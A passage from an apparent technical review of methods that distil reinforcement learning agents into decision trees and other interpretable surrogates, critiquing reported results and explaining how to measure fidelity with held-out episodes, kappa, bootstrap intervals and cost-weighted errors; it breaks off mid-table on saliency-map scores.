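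Some agents have no Q-values, only a probability for each action. For these agents, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability as the Q-value. The weight then depends on how improbable the agent's least likely action is, so a state where the agent is decisive can get a high weight even if little reward is at stake. An evaluator should check which kind of Q-value a study used before accepting that its tree concentrates on critical states.

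### VIPER's results in 2018 and since

On Atari Pong, VIPER used 80 rounds of ten games to produce a tree with 769 nodes that matched the agent's perfect score of 21. Bastani and colleagues also recorded the smallest tree that each method needed for a given score. VIPER needed 31 nodes to break even, 127 to score 20 and 769 to score 21, while DAgger needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967. On cart-pole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, a tree with one question and two leaves earned a perfect score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

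A computer can verify a tree with 769 nodes, but nobody could hold that many in mind as an explanation.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) did not reproduce VIPER's advantage over DAgger. On the standard Atari Pong, trees of the same size earned similar average returns with VIPER's weighting and with plain DAgger. The paper suggests three possible reasons: the agent may have lacked well-estimated Q-values, the trees could test differences between features, and the number of leaves was limited instead of the depth. The 2018 comparison is therefore evidence about one setup, and a study that relies on the weighting should include a DAgger tree of equal size.

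### The choice of features

The same study by Kohler and colleagues shows that a tree's performance depends heavily on what it can test. For each Atari game, they supplied the coordinates of the objects on the screen. One set of trees could only compare single coordinates with a threshold, while another could also test the difference between any two coordinates. With 64 nodes, the trees that could test differences matched or surpassed the agent's return on six of eight games and came close on the other two. No tree limited to single coordinates came near the agents' returns on these games, even with many nodes.

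The 2018 Pong tree tested single features and still played perfectly, but it had many more nodes, and Bastani and colleagues had also supplied the ball's speed. In the data used by Kohler and colleagues, speed must be calculated by subtracting an object's previous coordinates from its current ones. A tree that cannot subtract therefore has neither the ball's direction nor its position relative to the paddle.

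Adding the difference between every pair of features takes a lot of memory, since 172 features yield nearly 15,000 pairs. Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory on some games until they removed coordinates that never change, such as the horizontal position of a Pong paddle. This cut the features for Seaquest, a submarine game, from 172 to 54.

In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) extracted features from the screen image instead of having a person choose them or reading them from the game's memory. Their program treats the most common colour as background and every connected patch of another colour as an object, or sprite, and records each sprite's position and velocity. They trained agents with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and fitted ordinary decision trees to 25 games per agent. The games differed in how many steps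 the agent waited at the start.

The table gives the percentage of states in which the tree and the agent chose the same action, in three tests. The first uses a held-out part of the 25 games. The second uses games with longer waits than any in training. The third also uses longer waits but adds "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action a quarter of the time and so make the games less predictable. The last column comes from an intervention on the agent.

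| Game | Held-back games | New starts | New starts, sticky actions | Agent's action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 89.5 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 54.8 |
| Gopher | 93.5 | 98.1 | 83.4 | 46.8 |
| Breakout | 92.3 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Star Gunner | 87.5 | 95.0 | 82.4 | 69.2 |
| Pong | 90.3 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| Q*bert | 97.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 74.1 |
| Space Invaders | 78.9 | 99.5 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
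| Seaquest | 93.2 | 99.0 | 72.6 | 76.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 98.0 | 97.4 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Kung Fu Master | 98.7 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 73.6 |
| Asterix | 95.7 | 95.7 | 66.9 | 40.6 |
| Demon Attack | 87.7 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| Boxing | 74.1 | 58.0 | 76.2 | 86.0 |

Most of these rates are high, but the new starts are a weak test. Without sticky actions, an Atari game has little randomness, and a game that begins a few steps later may soon follow almost the same course as one in the training data. That would explain why Space Invaders scored 99.5 per cent on new starts and only 65.3 per cent with sticky actions. The two identical scores for Asterix also have the same error margins and secondary statistics, so one is probably a copying mistake.

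Boxing had the lowest score on new starts. Sieusahai and Guzdial think this is probably because their features do not describe where objects are relative to one another, which fits the later result on coordinate differences. They had proved that their conversion from pixels to sprites loses no information, but a tree can only use information it can extract with simple thresholds.

A tree can also agree with the agent by relying on the agent's tendency to repeat actions. The first three levels of the Breakout tree all concern the paddle, and one pattern is to keep moving left if the paddle is already moving left. Sieusahai and Guzdial think this matches human intuition. But agents often repeat an action for several steps, so a tree can predict many of their choices from the paddle's velocity without taking the ball into account. Such a tree would have a high agreement rate but would not explain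 why the agent moves the paddle.

Their intervention partly addresses this worry. They ranked the sprites by how much each contributed to the surrogate's prediction, and replaced the values of the top tenth with values from other recorded states. From up to 800 such altered states, they picked the one that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original action, then checked whether the agent changed its action too. It did so 72 per cent of the time on average. They did not alter randomly chosen sprites for comparison, so it is unclear how often any disturbance of similar size would have changed the agent's action. The surrogate in this test was also a group of 100 trees, not the single tree a user would read.

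Results on the same games can be far worse. Ragodos, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared trees from VIPER with their own method, ProtoX, on 10,000 states per game. The trees matched the agent's action in 45 per cent of states on Pong and 31 per cent on Seaquest, while ProtoX matched it in 95 and 96 per cent.

ProtoX compares the current state with a small set of recorded states, called prototypes, and chooses the action that the most similar prototypes support. It needed 33 prototypes for Pong and 42 for Seaquest. In Seaquest, for example, a user sees that the submarine fires because the situation resembles an earlier one with an enemy on the right.

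Ragodos and colleagues attribute the trees' low scores to their inability to use images, but the trees were given features extracted from both games instead, including the coordinates of objects. Tree size was not the main problem, since allowing more than ten levels raised agreement by less than three percentage points. An ordinary image network trained on the agent's recorded choices reached 95 and 98 per cent agreement, so the choices were predictable from the screen. The extracted features may have lacked something the agent used, or the trees may have been unable to combine them.

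Redundant actions could have contributed. In Pong, "right" and "right with fire" move the paddle in the same way. If an agent's choice between them depends on a detail of the image, an image network can learn it, but a tree given only coordinates will match the agent less often, even though these mismatches don't change how the paddle moves. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by reducing the actions to up, down and stay. An evaluator should merge equivalent actions before counting matches, or report agreement both with and without merging.

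The ProtoX experiments used a single random seed, and their agents, features and tree limits differed from those of Sieusahai and Guzdial. The gap between 31 per cent and more than 90 per cent fidelity on Seaquest therefore cannot be traced to one cause, but it shows that a decision tree's fidelity on the same game varies between experiments.

Ragodos and colleagues also measured agreement at just the "flip points", the states where the agent's action differs from its previous one. Copying the previous action always fails at these points, so a model can't score well by doing that. ProtoX scored 84 per cent on Pong and 87 per cent on Seaquest, compared with 44 and 24 per cent for the trees.

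ProtoX's own weakness is that it uses a neural network to compute the similarity between states. Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumps, then masked parts of a prototype and measured the change in ProtoX's similarity score. They found that the sky determined which prototype ProtoX selected, and concluded that the agent looks only at the sky. But the similarity score comes from ProtoX's network, so the result describes that network and not the agent's.

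### Later training objectives

VIPER decides which states matter but still treats all wrong actions in a state alike. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) gives each action its own cost, the negative of its advantage. When CART considers a question, it looks at how the costs of the possible actions divide between the two groups instead of counting labels. The tree as a whole should minimise

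Σ −A(s, tree's action in s)

over states from the agent's own games, so the tree does not need to play during training.

On the row of positions, this objective gives the opposite result to VIPER's weights. It gives "always left" a loss of 30 for missing the exit. It gives "always right" a loss of 0 on the agent's route, where every wrong step can still be undone, so it selects "always right". It doesn't count the 0.5 that "always right" loses at the far end, because the agent never goes there.

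The paper adds a penalty α for each disagreement with the agent. In this example, "always right" has nine disagreements and "always left" has one, so the choice switches to "always left" when 9α > 30 + α, which means α > 3.75. The penalty therefore represents how much return the user is willing to give up for agreement.

The experiments show that small trees need the penalty. On cart-pole, where the maximum score is 200, trees limited to three nodes averaged 17.8 without the penalty and 175.7 with it. Behaviour cloning also averaged 175.7. With 31 nodes, the version without the penalty did best, averaging 199.2 compared with 190.0 for cloning. The researchers tried five values of α and kept the one with the highest return, which gave the penalised version an advantage over methods with nothing to tune.

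Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like VIPER pursue reward at the expense of fidelity. Their method, FIPE, scores a tree by its return minus a penalty for differing from the agent:

U − η(π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))².

U is the discounted return, π(a|s) and π̃(a|s) are the probabilities that the agent and the tree give to the action, and η sets the strength of the penalty. After each round, FIPE compares the new tree's score with the old one's and keeps the better tree. The penalty therefore affects which trees FIPE keeps, but each tree is still fitted using labels.

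Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. In the task "3m", the agent commands three marines against three others, and in "8m" it commands eight against eight. The researchers also tried nearest neighbours and a support vector machine in place of the tree. The figures are averages over ten training sessions.

| Surrogate | 3m: agreement | 3m: games won | 8m: agreement | 8m: games won |
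|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the small battle, FIPE's tree agreed with the agent much more often than VIPER's and also won more. In the large battle, its agreement was less than three percentage points higher than VIPER's, and it still lost three games in four. VIPER's tree and the support vector machine agreed with the agent almost equally often there, but the tree won fewer than 1 per cent of its games and the support vector machine won nearly 79 per cent. Nearest neighbours and the support vector machine played better than the trees, but they are of limited use as explanations because neither gives a short list of rules in a task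 with this many inputs.

Trees are also awkward for agents whose actions are continuous, such as how hard to press an accelerator, because each leaf usually gives one fixed value. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions and fits a linear formula in each. A state belongs to the region with the nearest centre, so the regions form a Voronoi diagram. The method starts with one region. After fitting the formulas to the agent's recorded actions, it finds states far from their centre where the formula's action has a low Q-value, clusters these states, and starts a new region from each cluster.

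On the Mountain Car task, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, one run produced three regions. In the middle one, with position x and velocity v, the force is

−1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567.

At the centre of this region (x = −0.573), the formula applies a force of about −0.5 to a car at rest, which pushes it left, away from the goal. If the car is moving right at 0.03, the force is about +0.7. The force therefore acts in the direction the car is moving, which is how the car gains momentum. Near the top of the hill, the third formula applies full force to the right.

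Deproost and colleagues compared average returns over 20 runs. On Mountain Car, the regions averaged 90.8 against the agent's 93.7, using about six formulas. On LunarLander, they averaged 154.8 against 161.8, using about 56. On BipedalWalker, a walking robot with 24 inputs, they averaged 226.0 against 313.0, using about 117. A version that placed new regions at random did about as well on all but the last task but needed roughly two to three times as many formulas, so the Q-values mainly made the explanation shorter.

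The method ranks states by Q-value alone, whereas VIPER subtracts the Q-value from the state's value. A low Q-value can mean that the formula gave a bad action or that every action was bad, so some new regions may go to states where no action would help. Rescaling a feature also changes the regions of a Voronoi diagram, but not the splits that CART can make. In Mountain Car, position ranges over 1.8 units and velocity over 0.14, so the nearest centre depends almost entirely on position. This may be why the three regions are nearly parallel bands.

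### Limiting the size of the tree

Researchers can cap a tree's size before fitting it or prune it afterwards. Ringer and Tokic (2026) did both in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilling ten trained agents into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and then pruning them. The table shows the average returns before pruning, with the spread after the ± sign. Higher returns are better, including where the numbers are negative.

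| Task | Agent (teacher) | Tree (student) |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
| CartPole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 |
| LunarLander | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| MountainCar | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
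| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 |

On most of the simpler tasks, the trees nearly match their teachers. On the two harder robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, they earn 56 and 46 per cent of their teachers' return. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves causes this gap. The 2018 half-cheetah tree kept 96 per cent of its teacher's return with about five times as many nodes as a tree with 1,024 leaves, but its teacher earned less than half as much as Ringer and Tokic's. The percentage of return a tree keeps thus depends on how good the teacher was, so studies should report the raw scores of both tree and teacher.

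The exception is LunarLander, where the tree beats its teacher by 84 points. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler model generalised better. The teacher was also weak, scoring only 149 when the usual standard for solving the task is an average of 200. Another possible explanation is that the teacher chose its actions partly at random, while the tree always chose the most common one. The study did not measure how often the two chose the same action, so it cannot show where their policies differ, and the tree may not explain the teacher's low score.

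Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of pruning. The first cuts off everything below a given depth. The second turns a node into a leaf once its Gini impurity is low enough. The third counts how often each node is used during games, removes the least used ones in batches, and runs the tree again after each batch. If the return falls too far, it restores the batch and tries removing smaller parts of it. The test is necessary because some rarely used nodes are crucial, such as one that handles an unusual approach to the landing pad.

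The allowed loss per step and an absolute minimum define "too far". Suppose the original tree scores 100, the allowed loss is 5 and the minimum is 80. The first pruned tree must score at least 95. If it scores 96, the next must score at least 91, and no later tree may fall below 80. This third method did best on most tasks.

Its results on LunarLander with continuous actions show that return does not decline smoothly as a tree shrinks. The full tree, with 1,024 leaves, earned an average return of 236.5. The average fell to 163.5 with 126 leaves and 137.9 with 116, then rose to 206.4 with 32 and fell to 168.2 with 31. The spreads around these averages range from 91 to 164 points, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

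A tree's readability depends on how complex its questions are, as well as on how many leaves it has. Engelhardt and colleagues solved LunarLander with a tree only two levels deep, which has at most three questions. But each question compares a weighted sum of up to eight quantities with a threshold, so a reader may have to interpret 24 weights. A larger tree that tests one named quantity at a time could be easier to follow.

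The noise in returns also affects which tree a study reports. VIPER returns the best of its N trees, Engelhardt and colleagues kept the best of ten in every round, and anyone who prunes will be tempted to choose the 32-leaf tree. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so a fair figure requires running the chosen tree on new episodes that were not used to select it.

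## Measuring how faithful a surrogate is

An agreement rate depends on which states the evaluator tests, and it can be high even for a surrogate that has learned almost nothing. The steps below guard against both problems. They are for evaluators who want the surrogate to describe an agent that will stay in control, and they start with agents that choose from a short list of actions, such as up, down and stay in Pong.

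### Holding out whole episodes

Consecutive states in a game are nearly identical. If an evaluator shuffles all the recorded states and sets aside a tenth of them for testing, almost every test state will have a close neighbour in the training data, and a large tree can score well by memorising. It is safer to set aside whole episodes before fitting the tree, and not to use them when choosing its features and size.

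In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) recorded ten episodes of a DQN agent on each of three racing tracks, shuffled the individual frames and held back a tenth of them. Trees with at least 16 levels matched the agent almost perfectly on each track, as did kernel machines, which compare each new frame with stored training frames.

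These scores may only measure how well the surrogate memorized its training data. The car always starts from the same point, and the three data sets contain 2,310, 2,500 and 3,320 frames, all multiples of ten, as they would be if each data set consisted of ten identical episodes. In that case, almost every held-back frame had exact copies in the training data, and holding out a whole episode would not have helped. Testing for more than memorization would have required a new track or random starting positions.

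Sometimes the data should be split by a unit larger than an episode. Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, built a surrogate for 200 traders in a simulated stock market. The traders were language-model agents, not deep reinforcement learning agents, but the evaluation problem is similar. Traders who act on the same day's news are not independent, so Niu and colleagues split the data by whole days, with 86 for training, 6 for validation and 10 for testing.

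### Choosing the test states

Held-out episodes contain states in the proportions the agent encounters them. Some researchers instead score a tree on a uniform grid of states, which covers the range of each quantity evenly and needs no recorded episodes.

Dahlin and colleagues did this on cart-pole, whose state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. They took ten values of each, giving 10,000 states. Positions ranged from −2.4 to 2.4 and angles from −12 to 12 degrees, the limits at which the game ends. Both velocities ranged only from −0.05 to 0.05.

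Every game starts with all four quantities between −0.05 and 0.05, and a good player keeps the pole nearly upright. Dahlin and colleagues acknowledge that the grid probably covers more states than the agent encounters. If the ten positions are evenly spaced from end to end, the closest to the centre are ±0.27, so none of the 10,000 grid states is a possible starting state. But the grid's range of cart velocities is too narrow. In the standard version of the game, one push changes the cart's velocity by about 0.2, so the first push already takes it outside that range.

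Ordinary trees of every depth from two to nine agreed with the agent about equally often on this grid. For soft trees, the researchers found no obvious relation between agreement and reward, and suggest that many grid states rarely occur in actual games. A grid worked better on Mountain Car, where only two quantities describe the state and both have fixed limits. There, ordinary trees agreed with the agent steadily more often as their depth increased, and those with seven or more levels matched or slightly beat the agent's reward.

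Some invented figures show how much the choice of states can matter. Suppose a tree matches the cart-pole agent in 99 per cent of states near the centre and 70 per cent of states elsewhere. If the agent spends 98 per cent of its time near the centre, agreement on its own states is

0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 70 = 98.4 per cent.

If only 4 per cent of the grid states are near the centre, agreement on the grid is

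0.04 × 99 + 0.96 × 70 = 71.2 per cent.

The first figure describes the agent's normal play. The second is more relevant if the cart might be knocked off course, although a grid also includes combinations that no knock could produce.

Episodes with unusual starts are a better source of unusual states. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary search that repeatedly alters starting states and keeps the most useful ones, to find varied and informative demonstrations of the agent's behaviour. An evaluator could use this search to find test episodes that go beyond the agent's routine play. Qian and colleagues cite the paper for the idea that fidelity measures how well a surrogate covers the original policy, but Altmann and colleagues do not fit a model that imitates the agent. Their "surrogate" is a stand-in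 scoring function that guides the search. Their fidelity score measures how widely the returns of the demonstrations spread, and it can exceed 1, so it is not comparable with an agreement rate.

### Comparing agreement with a baseline

Suppose an agent stays still in 900 of 1,000 test states and moves in the other 100. A surrogate that always stays still agrees with it 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

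κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

p is the observed agreement, and c is the agreement expected by chance, if the agent and the surrogate each kept how often they take each action but chose without regard to the state. For the surrogate that always stays still, c = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Since p is also 0.9, kappa is 0.

Another tree stays still in 870 of the agent's 900 still states and moves in 70 of the other 100. It agrees with the agent 94 per cent of the time, which seems only slightly better. Its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67.

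| Measure | Always stays still | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 94% |
| Agreement when the agent stays still | 100% | 96.7% |
| Agreement when the agent moves | 0% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the two rows above) | 50% | 83.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.67 |

The separate rates for each action are the most informative part of this table because they show that the tree still misses three in ten of the agent's moves. Kappa is a convenient summary, but it depends on the agent's mix of actions, so a kappa of 0.67 may be better in one game than in another. If the agent takes the same action in every test state, as some of Qian and colleagues' Atari agents did, kappa is 0 divided by 0 and the test is useless.

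Evaluators should also score a surrogate that repeats the agent's previous action, which can be much harder to beat than the commonest action.

### Putting an interval on the rate

Disagreements between a surrogate and the agent cluster in time. One awkward rally in Pong can produce thirty in a row, so 20,000 states from 20 episodes contain much less information than 20,000 independent states. Suppose each episode has 1,000 states, and a surrogate tree agrees with the agent in 99 per cent of the states in each of ten episodes and 91 per cent in each of the other ten, which makes overall agreement 95 per cent. The usual formula for independent observations gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.3 percentage points, while treating each episode's rate as a single observation gives ±1.9.

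When episodes differ in length, a bootstrap is more convenient. The evaluator draws 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and computes the agreement rate over all their states. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. To compare two trees, the evaluator scores both on the same episodes and bootstraps the difference in their agreement rates, which removes the variation caused by some episodes being harder than others.

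Niu and colleagues used a bootstrap of this kind with 100 units, one for each combination of ten test days and ten stock indices. They then repeated it with only the ten days as units and got intervals that were no wider. This check is useful when it is unclear which units are independent, although bootstrap intervals from as few as ten units are often too narrow.

Even a precise per-step agreement rate can be misleading about a whole game. At 99 per cent agreement, there are on average ten disagreements in 1,000 steps, which a Pong agent acting 15 times a second takes in just over a minute. If disagreements were independent, the chance of having none in 1,000 steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Because they cluster, some episodes may have none and others dozens, so it is worth reporting the share of episodes without any. A perfect result also needs a confidence interval, because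 even if 100 independent episodes contain no disagreement, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of episodes that contain one is about 3 per cent.

### Weighting disagreements by their cost

Two surrogates can agree with the agent equally often and still differ in how much their errors matter. In the Pong figures that illustrated VIPER's weights, the worst action's Q-value was 1.4 below the best one's when the ball was about to reach the paddle, but only 0.02 below when the ball was moving away.

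Suppose surrogates A and B each disagree with the agent in 10 of 1,000 test states, and always choose the worst action when they do. A's errors all come while the ball is travelling away, and B's all come as it arrives. The average cost per state is

cost = (1/n) Σ [Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, surrogate's action)].

For A this is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0002, and for B it is 10 × 1.4 / 1,000 = 0.014. Both surrogates have 99 per cent agreement, but B's errors are 70 times as severe.

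An evaluation should report both the agreement rate and the reward lost through the surrogate's errors. A surrogate can miss an agent's harmless habit, such as jittering while the ball is far away, and lose almost no reward, but someone who wants to understand the agent may still want to know about that habit.

In Qian and colleagues' LunarLander experiment, the tree agreed with a DQN agent in more states than the logistic regression did (78.0 against 73.0 per cent) but earned a much lower return (45.6 against 198.4 per cent of the agent's). The tree's errors may have reduced its return more than the regression's did, but Qian and colleagues did not calculate how each disagreement affected the return.

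The same result is a reason to be wary of an agent's Q-values. If a DQN agent's Q-values were exact, no policy could earn a higher discounted return than the agent, but the logistic regression scored almost twice as much. So some of the disagreements that the formula penalizes were probably improvements.

With a simulator, an evaluator can directly check how much each disagreement between the surrogate and the agent reduces the return. Starting from a state where the two disagree, the evaluator makes the surrogate's move once, lets the agent play on, and averages the return over many runs. The evaluator then does the same with the agent's own move and compares the two averages. This is slow, so it makes sense to do it only for the disagreements that seem to reduce the return most and a random sample of the rest.

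The values can also be learned. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) explains controllers for computer systems, such as one that picks the quality of a streamed video. It runs the controller on recorded network conditions, sometimes starting with an exploratory action, and trains a second neural network to predict the rewards that follow, with separate predictions for parts such as picture quality and stalling. A predictor like this could estimate how much reward each disagreement loses, even for an agent that has no Q-values of its own, and would show which kind of reward is lost.

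Dahlin and colleagues compared values more roughly, by starting the agent and the tree separately from each point on a grid and measuring the difference in their returns. On Mountain Car, this error barely changed with the tree's depth, and they found that plain agreement predicted reward better.

### Continuous actions

A motor force can take any value within a range, so a surrogate will almost never choose exactly the same force as the agent. Evaluators measure the size of the error instead. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rules to agents with continuous actions, uses the mean squared error on test data, the average squared difference between the surrogate's action and the agent's.

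A mean squared error of 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent's actions vary. Dividing the error by the variance of those actions gives a score of 0 for a perfect surrogate and 1 for one that always outputs the agent's average action. If an action has several parts, such as steering and braking, the part with the largest numbers will dominate the error unless the evaluator first puts them all on a common scale.

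A surrogate can have a small average error and still behave very differently from the original agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted a decision tree to a cart-pole controller that could apply any force within a range. On the same recorded states, the tree's forces were close to the controller's. But the controller made fine adjustments to its force, while the tree switched rapidly back and forth between a few fixed levels.

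An error measure can miss this. Suppose forces range from −1 to 1 and the agent alternates between 0.02 and −0.02 to hold the pole still. If the closest forces a tree can output are 0.2 and −0.2, its error is only 0.18 at each step, or 9 per cent of the range. Yet its force changes by 0.4 at every step, ten times as much as the agent's. Comparing how much each policy's action changes between steps would reveal the problem.

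Error measures also suit explanations that predict something other than an action. Patel and colleagues measure the distance between predicted and actual rewards. Because the true expected reward is unknown, they run the controller on held-out recordings and use the rewards it then receives as the reference.

### Policies that choose at random

Some agents choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Suppose an agent moves up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3. A surrogate that always moves up matches the agent's recorded action 70 per cent of the time, and no surrogate can do better. A second run of the agent would match the first only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time.

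Niu and colleagues therefore compared their surrogate with reruns of the original language model, which repeated each of 1,998 test decisions 20 times. When the language model was given its original analysis, its new decisions matched the old ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.937. The surrogate reached 0.910, which is 97.1 per cent of that level. When the language model had to write a new analysis first, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.786. The surrogate, which also had to produce its own analysis, reached 92.3 per cent of that figure.

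These percentages are easy to misread. As Niu and colleagues point out, a constant guess would score 53.4 per cent on the first scale and 63.6 per cent on the second, and a surrogate can score above 100. In the example with two moves, "always up" scores 70 / 58, or 121 per cent, although it captures none of the agent's randomness.

A deep reinforcement learning agent with a stochastic policy usually outputs its action probabilities, so the evaluator can compare them with the proportions of actions in the tree's leaf without sampling. Total variation measures the difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two. If the agent's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 and the leaf's are 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, even though both favour the same action.

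The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), is another common choice, where p is the agent's probability for each action and q is the surrogate's. It is 0.15 in this example. It becomes infinite if the leaf assigns zero probability to an action that the agent sometimes takes, and large trees often have leaves with only one action. Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are always finite.

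### What a proof about the tree says about the network

One reason to distil an agent into a tree is that a computer can prove a tree's properties far more easily than a network's. Such a proof applies to the network only where the two choose the same action. For a property of whole episodes, such as never colliding, they have to agree at every step. The same limit applies to the networks behind language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) notes that a proof made through a surrogate is about the surrogate, or about a finite set of the original network's outputs.

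Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to cross this gap with simulated drones. The drones exchange messages while looking for three targets on a 20 by 20 grid, in episodes of up to 200 steps. The researchers fitted a CART tree to each drone's network, using 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes, and tested it on 20,000 other decisions.

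With five drones, trees up to ten levels deep agreed with the networks 91.2 per cent of the time. At 15 levels, agreement was 97.9 per cent and each tree had about 1,800 questions. Going to 20 levels raised agreement by only 0.4 points, to 98.3 per cent, but more than doubled the number of questions, to about 4,200. Farooq and Iqbal used 15 levels. For human readers, they suggest extracting a part of the tree with 8 to 15 nodes that leads to the leaves where collisions are likely. Agreement in that part could be lower than 97.9 per cent, which is an average over the whole tree.

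They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events. The model includes further approximations, such as replacing neighbouring drones with statistics from recorded episodes. PRISM calculated a 0.3 per cent probability of a collision during an episode, below the 1 per cent limit, and the model met 16 of the 18 requirements.

How much does this say about the networks? The tree and the network behave identically until their first disagreement. If they disagree in a share ε of states, the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most Hε, so

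collision probability (network) ≤ collision probability (tree) + Hε.

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the last term is 4.2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. For the total to stay below 1 per cent, the tree could disagree with the network on at most one decision in about 29,000, but these trees disagree on one in 48. The limit is stricter for a team, because a disagreement by any of the five drones can change what happens next. Counting all their decisions lowers it to about one in 143,000, which a test on 20,000 decisions could not confirm.

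Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with the model's.

| Outcome of an episode | Model built from trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| A collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones always keep a safe distance | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team makes a coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |
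| The team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety figures are close, though all six differences are larger than their margins of error. But the evidence that the networks rarely collide comes from the simulation, so running the networks without the trees would have been enough to measure the collision rate under these conditions. The trees are still useful for finding which conditions lead to a dangerous move, as long as someone then checks the network in those conditions.

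The researchers say the safety results transferred well because only 7 per cent of the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred when another drone was within two cells. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such states are. If they make up 7 per cent of all states, the tree is as reliable there as elsewhere, but if they make up 1 per cent, it disagrees with the network in about 15 per cent of them. The agreement rate within those states would have shown how reliable the tree is there.

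One of the paper's safety margins is also inconsistent with its own figures. For seven drones, the estimated collision probability is 0.41 per cent, and Farooq and Iqbal calculate a worst-case additional error of 1.68 percentage points. They write that the total is well below the 1 per cent limit, but it is 2.09 per cent.

Other tools avoid the gap by querying the network itself for its action in each state as they build the model. Farooq and Iqbal name COOL-MC and VERINTER as examples and say both are limited to single agents.

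## Testing saliency maps and feature attributions

An evaluator has to test a saliency map by removing parts of the state and observing what the agent does, because the map doesn't include a predicted action to compare with the agent's. A neural network always needs a complete input, so the evaluator must replace the removed parts with other values, and the choice of values can determine which map scores best.

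### Scores made by hiding part of the screen

For methods that hide a patch of the screen, I is the original state, I′ is the state with the patch hidden, and Q(I, a) is the agent's Q-value for action a in state I.

Occlusion slides a square of one colour, often black, across the screen. The score of the pixels under it is the fall in the Q-value of the chosen action, a*:

S = Q(I, a*) − Q(I′, a*).

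Greydanus and colleagues introduced the noise method for Atari agents in 2018. It blurs a small circle and adds up the squared changes in the outputs for all the actions:

S = ½ Σₐ [Q(I, a) − Q(I′, a)]².

SARFA, which Puri and colleagues published in 2020, first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, p(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q. Δp is the fall in the chosen action's probability when the patch disappears. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities of the other actions before and after, rescaled to add up to 1. The score is

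S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D).

A patch's SARFA score is high only if hiding the patch makes the chosen action less likely and leaves the balance among the other actions unchanged. Huber and colleagues print K as the divergence itself, which would give a score of zero to a patch that affects only the chosen action. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes SARFA's purpose as the opposite.

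An invented Pong example shows how much the three can differ. The agent is about to move up, and its Q-values for up, down and stay are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5.

| Hidden patch | New Q-values | Occlusion | Noise method | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
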